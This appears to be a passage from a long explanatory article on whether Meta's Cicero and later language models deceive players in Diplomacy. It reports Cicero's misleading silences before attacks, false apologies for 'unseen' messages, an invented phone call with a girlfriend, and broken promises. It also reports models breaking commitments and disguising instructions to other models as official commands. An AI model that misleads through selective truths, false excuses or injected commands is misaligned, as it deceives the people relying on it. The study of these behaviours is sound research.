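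Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and plans to take Vienna from Austria. If it announced the attack, Austria would probably defend Vienna, and Cicero's expected score might fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Asking a question about Turkey might leave the score at 0.20. The filter would drop the announcement if it were among the three lowest-scoring messages. Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had accepted and rejected in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

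The value filter doesn't check whether a message is true. When all eight candidates are honest, the filter can only affect which truths Cicero tells or leaves out. But if a false message gets past the plan filter and makes the recipient easier to attack, the value filter will give it a high score.

Other filters removed insults, repeated messages and very short ones. A list of about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", stopped Cicero from talking as if it had a personal life.

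### Testing the messages

Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations. They didn't know which version had written which message.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game | 84% | 83% | 29% |
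| Conversation, game and intent (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The intent made the largest difference to consistency with the plan, as the researchers had hoped. Even without it, 83% of messages were consistent with the plan, probably because many messages contain nothing that could contradict it.

Jonathan Gratch, a researcher outside the project, was less impressed by these ratings. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, he says that about 10% of messages conflicted with Cicero's plan or the game, which suggests that "it's saying a lot of crap". The error rate among the messages Cicero sent was probably lower, because the experts rated unfiltered messages from situations they had chosen for being interesting. Gratch also questions how much Cicero's success came from its conversations rather than its planning.

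Simulated games can't settle that question, because the simulated opponents responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to the content. Brown and colleagues had Cicero play against six copies of an agent that imitated human orders and messages. This agent had learned that players who send many friendly messages tend to be friends. Cicero averaged 32.0% against the six copies, compared with 13.7% for a version that sent no messages, 35.5% for one without intents, and 50.4% for one that sent about four times as many messages. Against six copies of Cicero, the version that sent more messages averaged only 15.7%, close to an even share.

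Nobody tested Cicero against people both with and without its messages, which would have been the most useful comparison. The developers said on Reddit that people would get frustrated with a silent or incoherent agent, refuse to work with it and quickly recognise it as a program.

Orders from the league games provide some indirect evidence. Cicero and another player coordinated an average of 2.6 times per game, meaning that one supported a move the other actually made. If Cicero had given the orders it planned at the start of each turn, before any messages, this would have happened about 2.1 times. Conversation therefore seems to have improved its coordination by about a quarter. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

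### The league games

Cicero played its 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in an online league whose players ranged from newcomers to people who had done well in other tournaments. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won.

Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in each game add up to 100% and Cicero's six opponents in each game must therefore average (100 − 25.8)/6. A better comparison is with the even share of 14.3%, which Cicero beat by 11.5 percentage points.

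Cicero had the tenth-highest average score among the 83 participants, but six of the nine players above it had played only one game. It came fourth among the 46 who had played more than once, and second among the 19 who had played at least five games, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked its 21 participants by their best three games.

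Cicero was much better than the average player in a fast online league, but these results are weaker evidence of how it would do in slower games. The researchers originally planned games with 24 hours per turn, but these can take months, so they couldn't have played enough of them. Players in such games write longer messages and have more time to question mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero passed as human partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar mistakes. No player indicated in a message during the games that they thought Cicero was a program, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

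### What Cicero could not plan

Cicero could plan only in terms of orders, although it could write about almost anything. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* lists reassuring an ally and casual chit-chat among the uses of Cicero's messages, and neither corresponds to an order on the board. When Cicero reassured an ally, the intent contained the two players' planned moves, and the language model supplied the reassurance by imitating people.

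According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero's intents couldn't control its use of language to ask questions, explain its actions or reveal information strategically. An apology for missing an ally's message, like those Markus Zijlstra remembers, is one such explanation. The plan filter checks only whether a message makes Cicero's planned orders less likely, so a made-up excuse for last turn's attack would pass if it didn't conflict with this turn's orders.

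Cicero also could not account for how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. Its planning considered messages only for their effect on the current turn's orders. The value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. Two positions with the same board and recent orders would therefore get the same value, even if Cicero had just broken a promise in one and made no promises in the other.

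The value function could still learn some of the ways betrayal can hurt the betrayer. The researchers trained it through self-play in which the players stayed close to human habits, and people often retaliate after an attack. But it learned about retaliation for an attacker's orders, with no information about what the attacker had said beforehand. The developers explained on Reddit that the best human players rarely lie because lying destroys the trust they have built, but Cicero had no way to represent that reason for keeping a promise.

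The researchers considered richer intents that would also have specified a message's tone or a third player's actions. They rejected these because they would have been harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the language model combinations absent from its training data. Simulating whole conversations during self-play might have helped the value function account for the harm done by breaking a promise, but Bakhtin and colleagues thought it would take far too much computation.

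## Whether Cicero deceived its opponents

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues, who examined transcripts of Cicero's games, call it "an expert liar". The two groups disagree partly about the facts, but more about what counts as deception and what a transcript can prove.

### Lies, broken promises and omissions

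A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants others to believe. This definition is hard to apply to Cicero, because nobody knows whether such a program believes anything. The nearest substitute for a belief is its plan. Cicero chose orders for the current turn before it wrote a message, so a message that contradicts those orders resembles a lie.

A player breaks a commitment by saying it will do something and then not doing it, whatever the reason. A player who sincerely promises support and then gets a better offer may break the commitment without having lied. A player can also mislead an ally by withholding information, such as a plan to attack, that would correct the ally's false belief.

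All of these can count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition if they regularly cause false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth. That goal can be imitating text as well as winning a game, and Cicero's language model learned to write by imitating people.

| Charge | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Lie | The orders Cicero was planning when it sent the message |
| Broken commitment | The message and the orders that followed |
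| Misleading omission | What Cicero planned, what it left out and what the other player believed |
| Deception in Park and colleagues' sense | A regular pattern of false beliefs and a goal that explains it |

A transcript of messages and orders can show that Cicero broke a commitment, but it can rarely show that Cicero lied, because it doesn't include Cicero's plans.

### The best case for Meta's claim

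The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" allows for exceptions, and Bakhtin and colleagues admit that it occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". They also point out that dishonesty is common in the game. A fair test is therefore whether Cicero's statements usually matched its plans, and how it compared with human players.

Cicero's design supports the claim that it was honest, since it based each message on orders it was actually planning and never searched for useful lies. Markus Zijlstra, in his account for Dharna and colleagues, adds that honesty was good strategy because lies work in Diplomacy only when they are rare.

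The test messages for the plan filter give a rough idea of how often Cicero contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues took 1,013 messages from five games that an early version played against people, and only 20 of them, or about 2%, didn't match the plan. With 13 of the 20 and 24% of the others filtered out, the share of contradictory messages among those that remained was

7 / (7 + 0.76 × 993) ≈ 0.9%

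At that rate, about 48 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have contradicted its plans, or slightly more than one per game. This is a rough estimate, because the final version was different and the researchers tuned the filter on the same messages. It also excludes anything the plan didn't cover, such as Cicero's excuses and omissions.

An error rate of about 1% would justify calling Cicero "largely honest", at least in its statements about planned orders. Some of the developers made stronger claims. Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, a member of the team, as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, and on Reddit the developers denied that it lied intentionally. A single clear counterexample would refute either of these claims, though a few wouldn't refute "largely honest".

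### The promise to defend England

Park and colleagues consider a commitment honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They argue that Cicero failed on both counts, and their main example of an insincere promise comes from a game in which Cicero played France.

Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England against any invasion there. Once England accepted, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made its promise to England.

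The order of the messages is suggestive, but it doesn't prove what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so an agreement with Germany didn't fix its orders. Its plan could have changed in England's favour and then changed back. Two reversals in quick succession seem far-fetched, though, and several parts of the design could have produced its promise to England without them.

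Cicero's plan may not have covered the promise. An intent contains orders, so it can't represent a conditional promise to help England if someone attacks. If the invasion was meant for a later turn, Cicero's planner had not evaluated it, because the later orders in an intent came from a model of what people would write about. Cicero would then have had no plan either to keep its promise or to break it. Park and colleagues describe the promise as one that Cicero "never intended to keep". That is true whether Cicero planned to break the promise or had no plan for it, but the deception was premeditated only if Cicero planned to break it.

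The language model may also have copied human deception. When it wrote to England, its input included the conversation with Germany. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people may rarely be honest about hostile plans, so the training data probably contained many examples of players agreeing to attack someone and then reassuring the victim.

Conditioning on intents was supposed to prevent this kind of copying, but the researchers' labelling method could still have allowed it. To label the sender's part of an intent, the labelling model used all of the sender's conversations, not just the one with the recipient. If a human France agreed with Germany to attack England and then reassured England, the reassuring message might have been labelled with the attack. A language model trained on such examples would learn to write reassuring messages when the intent was to attack. The invented agreement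 that the researchers added to each conversation made such labels less likely, but Brown and colleagues don't report how often these messages were mislabelled.

Another possible cause is that Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation. The machines worked independently, so the one writing to England could briefly have been using different orders from the one writing to Germany.

Cicero's filters might not have stopped the promise. A conditional offer of help would hardly change the estimated probability of Cicero's current orders, so it could pass the filter that checked messages against Cicero's plan. The value filter would score the offer higher if the offer made England less likely to defend itself.

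Researchers can choose among these explanations by looking at the intent behind the message to England, because Cicero computed its intents explicitly and they can be recorded. If the intent was for France to attack England that turn, the promise was as close to a lie as Cicero could come. If it was for France to support England or fight somewhere else, the promise was at worst unreliable.

Whether or not Cicero planned it, England ended up with a false belief, which Cicero's silence about its deal with Germany helped to maintain. This is the kind of case that Park and colleagues' definition of deception describes, though a single case doesn't establish a pattern. They also accuse Cicero of premeditation, which their definition doesn't require and the transcript can't establish.

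### A broken agreement and two explanations

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Replanning easily explains this, because Cicero would abandon an agreement for a small gain in expected score.

Cicero may well have been planning to respect the zone when it agreed to it, so the transcript isn't evidence that it lied. The proposal to Germany didn't break the agreement either, although sending units into the zone would. The clearest problem is that Cicero didn't tell England when its plan changed. England was relying on an agreement that Cicero no longer planned to keep, and nothing in the design would have made Cicero disclose the change.

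Park and colleagues also describe a game in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The language model that wrote this answer received only planned orders, not the predictions and scores behind them. It wrote a reason that a person might give. Cicero's planner does predict what other players will do, so the reason could be the real one, but only by chance.

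In the third case, which did not involve orders, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero returned, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The researchers' list of forbidden words should have stopped such inventions, but it missed the imaginary phone call. They had compiled the list from games Cicero played against itself, which may explain the gap, since questions about a ten-minute absence were probably rare in those games. Comparing the message with Cicero's plan didn't catch the invention either, because a phone call doesn't contradict any order in the plan.

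The statement was false, and a person who said it in Cicero's place would be lying. But as far as the published design shows, the language model had no information about the server failure and no description of itself as a program. It produced the kind of excuse people give and had nothing to check it against. Park and colleagues suggest, with appropriate caution, that the excuse may have increased the player's trust. The example is weak evidence that Cicero systematically used invented details to win, but it shows that Cicero could make false statements about matters well outside Diplomacy.

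### How an honesty rule leads to silence

Zijlstra's account suggests that Cicero misled people more regularly by going silent. He says that it generally didn't lie about what it was doing, but that when it had decided to betray a player, or to do something else the player would dislike, it stopped writing to that player. Cicero generated candidate messages that were honest about its intentions, and the filter that checked whether messages were strategically useful rejected them all.

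Cicero also sometimes didn't reply when an ally turned down a plan and suggested one that Cicero rated much lower.

An example with invented scores shows how two reasonable filters can produce this result. Suppose again that Cicero is playing Italy and plans to take Vienna from Austria.

| Possible message to Austria | Fits Cicero's plan? | Cicero's expected score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
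| Announce the attack on Vienna | yes | 0.16 | rejected for its low value |
| Promise to stay out of Vienna | no | 0.22 | rejected for contradicting the plan |
| Ask what Austria thinks of Turkey | no conflict | 0.20 | may be sent |
| Send nothing | no conflict | 0.20 | always possible |

If Cicero plans to attack Vienna, promising Austria that it won't would be the most useful message, but the honesty rule forbids it. Announcing the attack would tell Austria the most, but it would hurt Cicero too much. Cicero can then only change the subject or say nothing, and either way Austria may go on thinking that Vienna is safe.

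In general, suppose that a program sends a message m only if

m is consistent with its plan, and V(m) ≥ V(silence)

where V is its expected score. When the plan is to cooperate, the truth usually helps, so the program speaks openly. When the plan is hostile, any truth that would help the victim defend itself lowers V, so the program withholds it. A program that never states a falsehood can therefore mislead people consistently, because its score determines which truths they hear.

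Zijlstra's description doesn't quite match the published design. The value filter in that design removed at most three of eight candidates, so it couldn't have rejected them all by itself. Other filters may have removed the rest, especially since Bakhtin and colleagues say that hostile intents sometimes took the language model outside its training data, where it probably wrote nonsense more often. The model that determined when Cicero wrote could also have prevented it from sending a message. Zijlstra may also be simplifying or describing an earlier version.

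Silence can reveal Cicero's plans to a careful opponent. Suppose Cicero falls silent on half of the turns when it plans to attack a player, but on only a tenth of other turns. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by five. A player who had put the chance of an attack at 20% should raise it to about 56%.

Zijlstra says that on the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. This worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it several times on the same player. People often accepted the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, although Cicero was now in a much better position. A player who believes the apology will also stop treating Cicero's silence as a warning.

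Zijlstra thinks the apology came from the training data, in which people often make similar apologies after a gap in the conversation. This is plausible because the language model's input included the time since the last message, so the model could have learned that apologies tend to follow long silences. The plan filter was unlikely to reject the apology, as with other excuses about past turns.

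The apology was false, because Cicero processed the messages it received and then recalculated its plans. But it isn't clear that the apology was a lie, in the sense of contradicting something Cicero represented internally. In a transcript, an ignored message looks the same as one that arrived too late, and many of the people whose apologies the model imitated were probably telling the truth.

Cicero's reinforcement learning took place without messages, and its language model was trained only to imitate people, so no part of training could have rewarded an apology because it fooled someone. This casts doubt on the claim by Dharna and colleagues that Cicero "learned to exploit features of the communication phase". The silence came partly from a filter that favoured higher scores, the apology came from imitation, and the two happened to work well together.

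Park and colleagues' definition requires only a regular pattern, not a single mechanism or a plan. Silence followed by a false apology fits it better than any of the transcripts, because Zijlstra says Cicero did this quite often. He is recalling this from memory and gives no figures, but he helped develop Cicero and had little reason to invent a flaw in it.

### Counting broken commitments

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared Cicero with people in 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The human players knew a program was taking part and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie.

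The researchers also built an automatic detector. It translated each message into a formal representation of its meaning, extracted any move that the sender had promised to make, and checked whether the move appeared in the sender's final orders:

BC = 1 if the promised move is not in the final orders, and 0 otherwise

A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the recipient made the suggested move and had not been planning it before the conversation. The human players entered their planned moves at the start of each turn, and the researchers took Cicero's planned moves from its intents.

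| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to one another, partly because Cicero wrote more messages. The paper's totals imply that, per game, each copy of Cicero broke about 0.2 commitments to each human opponent and each person broke roughly 0.25 to each other person, so Cicero was only slightly more reliable by this measure.

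The detector also made many mistakes. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked it against expert judgements of 4,792 messages, about half of the messages it flagged were real cases (a precision of 0.51), and it found 20 of the 28 real cases (a recall of 0.71). In one false alarm, Italy had promised to retreat if another player forced it out of Serbia, and the detector read this as a promise to move to Serbia.

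These errors don't necessarily make Cicero look better than it was. If q is the share of messages the detector flags, r its recall and f the share of innocent messages it flags by mistake, the real share is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the expert sample, the detector's false-alarm rate was 19 out of 4,764, or about 0.4%. If the detector made errors at the same rates for both kinds of sender, the real shares would be about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% for messages between people, a wider gap than the uncorrected one. But human messages might be harder to interpret and cause more false alarms, which would narrow the gap. The correction is very uncertain because the sample contained only 28 real cases.

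### Why people suspected Cicero more

Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey, 45% of responses agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, compared with only 17% for the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty. Human players marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, but only five were lies according to their senders. Cicero's reputation could also have counted against it, because everyone knew a program was playing and most could identify it. The researchers measured how well players identified the programs with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of programs that players found with the share of their accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game.

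People also admitted lying to Cicero more often than to one another, in 273 messages (about 5% of those they sent it) compared with 45 (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because players thought Cicero didn't hold grudges.

Cicero's low rate of persuasion may have similar causes, since people who recognise a program may be less willing to follow its suggestions. The rate is also low because Cicero tended to suggest moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make. When a player had planned such a move from the start, accepting the suggestion didn't count as persuasion. Cicero was probably less persuasive than human players, since the difference is large, but the measure may exaggerate it.

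### What the counts leave out

The detector can catch some broken promises, such as when a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved there. But it looks back only as far as the previous message, so it misses agreements that develop over a longer conversation. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, a person playing Germany agreed to demilitarise the border with France, discussed cooperation for some time, and then moved into the area.

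The detector could therefore have missed the demilitarised zone that Park and colleagues describe, and perhaps also the conditional promise to defend England. It would certainly have missed the excuse about a girlfriend and the apologies for unseen messages, because neither promises a move. It also cannot flag anything when Cicero stays silent, because it examines only messages.

The 24 games and the transcripts are therefore compatible. Cicero broke few explicit promises about its next move, which supports Meta's claim if honesty means that statements match plans and actions. The claim is much less convincing if honesty also means not leaving allies with false beliefs. Park and colleagues chose their examples for being deceptive, so the examples can't establish how often Cicero misled people, and nobody has counted its misleading silences or false excuses.

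Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents, but they compared its promises with its final orders. Comparing each promise with Cicero's intent at the time would distinguish promises that contradicted its intent from the start, which would count as lies in the sense that fits Cicero best, from those it broke after a change of plan. The same records could show how often Cicero stopped writing to players it was about to attack.

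### Did deception help Cicero win?

In the game with the North Sea promise, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as its nearest rival. Park and colleagues say that its repeated deception helped it win. The victory alone doesn't show this, because Cicero also plays very well without deceiving anyone. It won 20 of the 24 games against people, but it held 99 of the 168 places in those games, so it would have won about 14 by chance.

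Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how useful Cicero's language was in 180 more games, each played by seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. In 60 games, the three used ordinary English. In another 60, they could send only messages about game actions. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched only for the year and for the powers of the sender and recipient.

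In games between copies of Cicero, the type of message hardly affected the result. Messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres. Any deception in Cicero's messages therefore can't have helped it much in these games.

People may respond very differently from copies of Cicero. The copies share a planner that discounts promises the sender would gain by breaking, whereas Zijlstra describes human players who accepted a false apology and kept cooperating. The researchers proposed a further test in which people would play against a version of Cicero limited to messages about moves. That test would be more informative, particularly if it also measured how many allies Cicero kept after attacking them.

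### What the players were not told

Players in the original league games also falsely believed that all their opponents were people, though Cicero's messages didn't create this belief. WebDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but Meta's researchers didn't tell the participants that their games included one.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling the other players about Cicero. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as human, and they thought disclosure would make the evaluation unfair. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players said they tried to identify the program to attack it. Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games suggest this concern was justified, since people who knew about Cicero lied to it more often than to one another.

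After the experiments, the researchers told all the participants about Cicero. This corrected the false belief, but it had already affected how people played. The researchers also asked participants for consent to publish their conversations and gave them a way to get in touch.

People who knew about Cicero decided not to tell the players, so the intention was clearly theirs. Whether or not their reasons were good, the omission was deliberate, and it would have been even if every message Cicero sent had been true. But telling the players wouldn't have stopped Cicero from breaking agreements or claiming not to have seen a message.

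The two kinds of deception overlap in the story about the girlfriend. The researchers had let the player assume that Cicero was a person, and Cicero's invented phone call supported that assumption. If the player had been told that Cicero was an AI, the same reply would have seemed like an odd joke or an error.

### Deception that nobody designed

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes classifying research on deceptive AI by the harm it could enable, whatever the researchers intend. Each project is scored on five dimensions: how many ethical principles its misuse could compromise, how severe the harm could be, how reversible it would be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable people. The worst score determines which of four levels of safeguards applies. The lowest level requires ordinary documentation,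 while the highest also requires researchers to notify regulators and get an outside security audit.

Such a system works best when researchers know they are building something deceptive. Starace and colleagues warn that a framework limited to systems designed to deceive would entirely miss deception that no one intended. Cicero would have been easy to miss because its developers were trying to build an honest negotiator and had no obvious reason to submit it as deception research.

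Brown and colleagues acknowledged that a conversational program might learn to nudge people towards its own objectives, but they expected any manipulation through Cicero's intents to be limited to plans in a board game. That was a reasonable description of the intents, but it didn't cover the apologies and the imaginary girlfriend, which the language model added on its own.

Cicero's silences were easier to foresee, because the researchers built the value filter to keep it from giving away hostile plans. The filters removed both false messages and true ones that would hurt Cicero's position. A reviewer could have predicted the silences before the first league game by asking what Cicero could still say to a player it was about to attack.

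## Language models as Diplomacy players

A separate planner chose Cicero's orders before it wrote its messages, so its developers could check each message against the plan. A single general-purpose language model can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner to keep its messages consistent with its orders. It reads a written description of the board, negotiates with the other players and writes its own orders, often without any training on the game.

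### How a model plays a turn

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, present a harness that lets any language model play full-press games, including models small enough to run on a home computer. Each turn has four steps:

1. The software turns the position into text. For each of the player's units, it gives the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres the player doesn't hold, with the shortest route to each. It adds earlier orders and their results, the player's goals, and the player's rating of every other power on a five-step scale from "enemy" to "ally".
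2. All seven players write messages at the same time, either to one power or to everyone. In the main tests they do this three times per turn.
3. After a round of messages, each model writes a private summary of the talks, updates its goals and ratings, and states which orders it intends to give. It won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so the summary has to include whatever it will need.
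4. The model explains its reasoning and writes an order for each unit in standard notation, such as "A PAR - PIC" to move an army from Paris to Picardy. If the answer is illegal or unreadable, or doesn't arrive within 30 seconds, the software asks again, and then makes the unit hold.

An illegal order never changes the board, just as an illegal chess move in Game Arena never reached the opponent. But the software doesn't check whether a player's orders match its messages.

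Unlike Cicero, which chose its intents before writing messages, the model in the third step writes its messages first and then describes its plan in its own words. Its next message or its orders can contradict that plan.

### Scores and model size

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games stopped in 1925 if nobody had won. The score was

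last year survived + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model won)

The published scores imply that the researchers counted years from 1900. A France that survived to 1925 with 12 centres would therefore score 25 + 12 = 37, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

| Model | Average score as France |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
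| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally scored higher, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better than Qwen3, with 235 billion. Scores also correlated (0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some broken promises may have been mistakes rather than deliberate betrayals.

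These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and no people took part in the games. The scores show which models can beat a small model at Diplomacy, but not how they would do against the human players Cicero faced.

One comparison suggests that talking can hold a strong player back. In full-press games, o3 finished only 0.65 points ahead of Kimi-K2, well within the margin of error. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The other players had rated o3 warmly even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relations made it reluctant to take their territory. It is equally possible that Kimi-K2 gained more from negotiating, and comparing two models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

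### What an aggressive prompt changes

Small models played passively. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a unit that only holds never captures anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, each time more forcefully. In the mildest version, they told the model to support its own attacks first, and in the next, they told it that nearly every hold wastes a turn. In the last, they described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards" and wrote "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE".

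The share of holds fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with the last version, up from three of ten before. Ten games is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

Some of the improvement came from simpler changes to the prompt. The researchers replayed a single turn many times with different prompts, which used about an eightieth of the text that whole games would have needed. Models gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list or explained supports with a dozen examples. They also did better when the prompt left out previous turns' orders, which tended to influence their choices.

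A few lines of instructions can turn a timid player into an aggressive one, so any result about how a model behaves in Diplomacy partly reflects its prompt. Duffy and colleagues chose simple prompts for their main tests to avoid biasing the models, but those prompts still set the goal of "world domination" and told the model to expand aggressively.

### Persuading a hostile table

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in the spring of 1920 in which every other power rated Turkey an "enemy". The model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve these ratings, and its prompt specified which method of persuasion to use. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to anything else.

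Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but even lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Turkey could also disguise an instruction to the other models as an official command, which shifted the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing with ordinary methods.

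The success of the apologies fits Markus Zijlstra's recollection that people often forgave Cicero's attacks when it claimed to have missed a message. But the experiment measured ratings, not orders, and a player that changes Turkey's rating from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack it. The only target model was Mistral-Small, so the order of the methods may be peculiar to that model. Because the prompt told Turkey to lie, the result is evidence of what works on Mistral-Small, not of how often these models would choose to lie.

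### Promises that models break

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge eight games per model. One copy picked out the promises in the messages that a model sent as France. Another compared each promise with the next set of orders and decided whether France had kept it.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
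| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The table shows the share of promises each model broke, by type of promise. The average across all types ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

Duffy and colleagues see "an emergent understanding of strategic cost" in this pattern, because the models kept promises that required little of them and broke those that limited their freedom. Another explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write the right order for the right unit on the right turn. The prompt for writing orders lists supports for the player's own units but tells the model to work out supports for other powers itself. Models that struggle with supports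 will break many such promises without meaning to. Duffy and colleagues call these broken commitments "betrayal", which suggests a motive.

The judging is also shaky. In a test on 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With these figures, p_e is about 68%, so chance could account for much of the observed agreement. All three judges were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so their agreement can't show that a Diplomacy player would have reached the same verdicts.

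The prompts also bring up the idea of breaking promises. After a round of talks, the model is told to record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". This wording makes betrayal easier to think of, especially in a game whose stated goal is world domination. The broken promises show what these models do when asked to win at Diplomacy, but they are poor evidence of how the models would treat a promise elsewhere.

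These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, which looks far lower, but that figure is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promises, and it covers only specific moves. A fair comparison would require running the same judge on Cicero's games.

The private summaries could help distinguish lies from changes of mind. If a model writes after the first round that it will attack Italy, then promises Italy peace in the second, its promise contradicts its most recent stated plan. This is about the closest this kind of player can come to lying, though its written plan may not determine its orders.

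In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered Italy to withdraw two armies or face invasion. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France demanded, but France invaded about a year and a half later. France wrote in its diary that the move on Rome was a way to disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion. The diary gives a clear motive for the attack, but it doesn't show that France was already planning the invasion when it offered peace.

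In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. It surrendered Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself, and Russia then took the rest. As Turkey's last fleet faced destruction, o3 offered an honourable exit and promised that Turkey would not be "pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gift. Duffy and colleagues read the two games as a sign that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That may be right, but Kimi-K2 played a different power in each game and was in a very different position.

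### Negotiation tactics of people and models

Counting broken promises leaves out most of what players say. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages by eight tactics, grouped under the three modes of persuasion in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*.

| Mode | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Ethos (credibility) | discussing moves; sharing information about other players |
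| Logos (logic) | reasoning about past or future moves |
| Pathos (emotion) | building rapport; apologising; giving personal thoughts; complimenting; reassuring |

A message can use several tactics or none. The list of tactics does not include threats, and an apology counts as one whether or not it is true. Cicero's false excuses would therefore be classified the same way as a person's honest ones.

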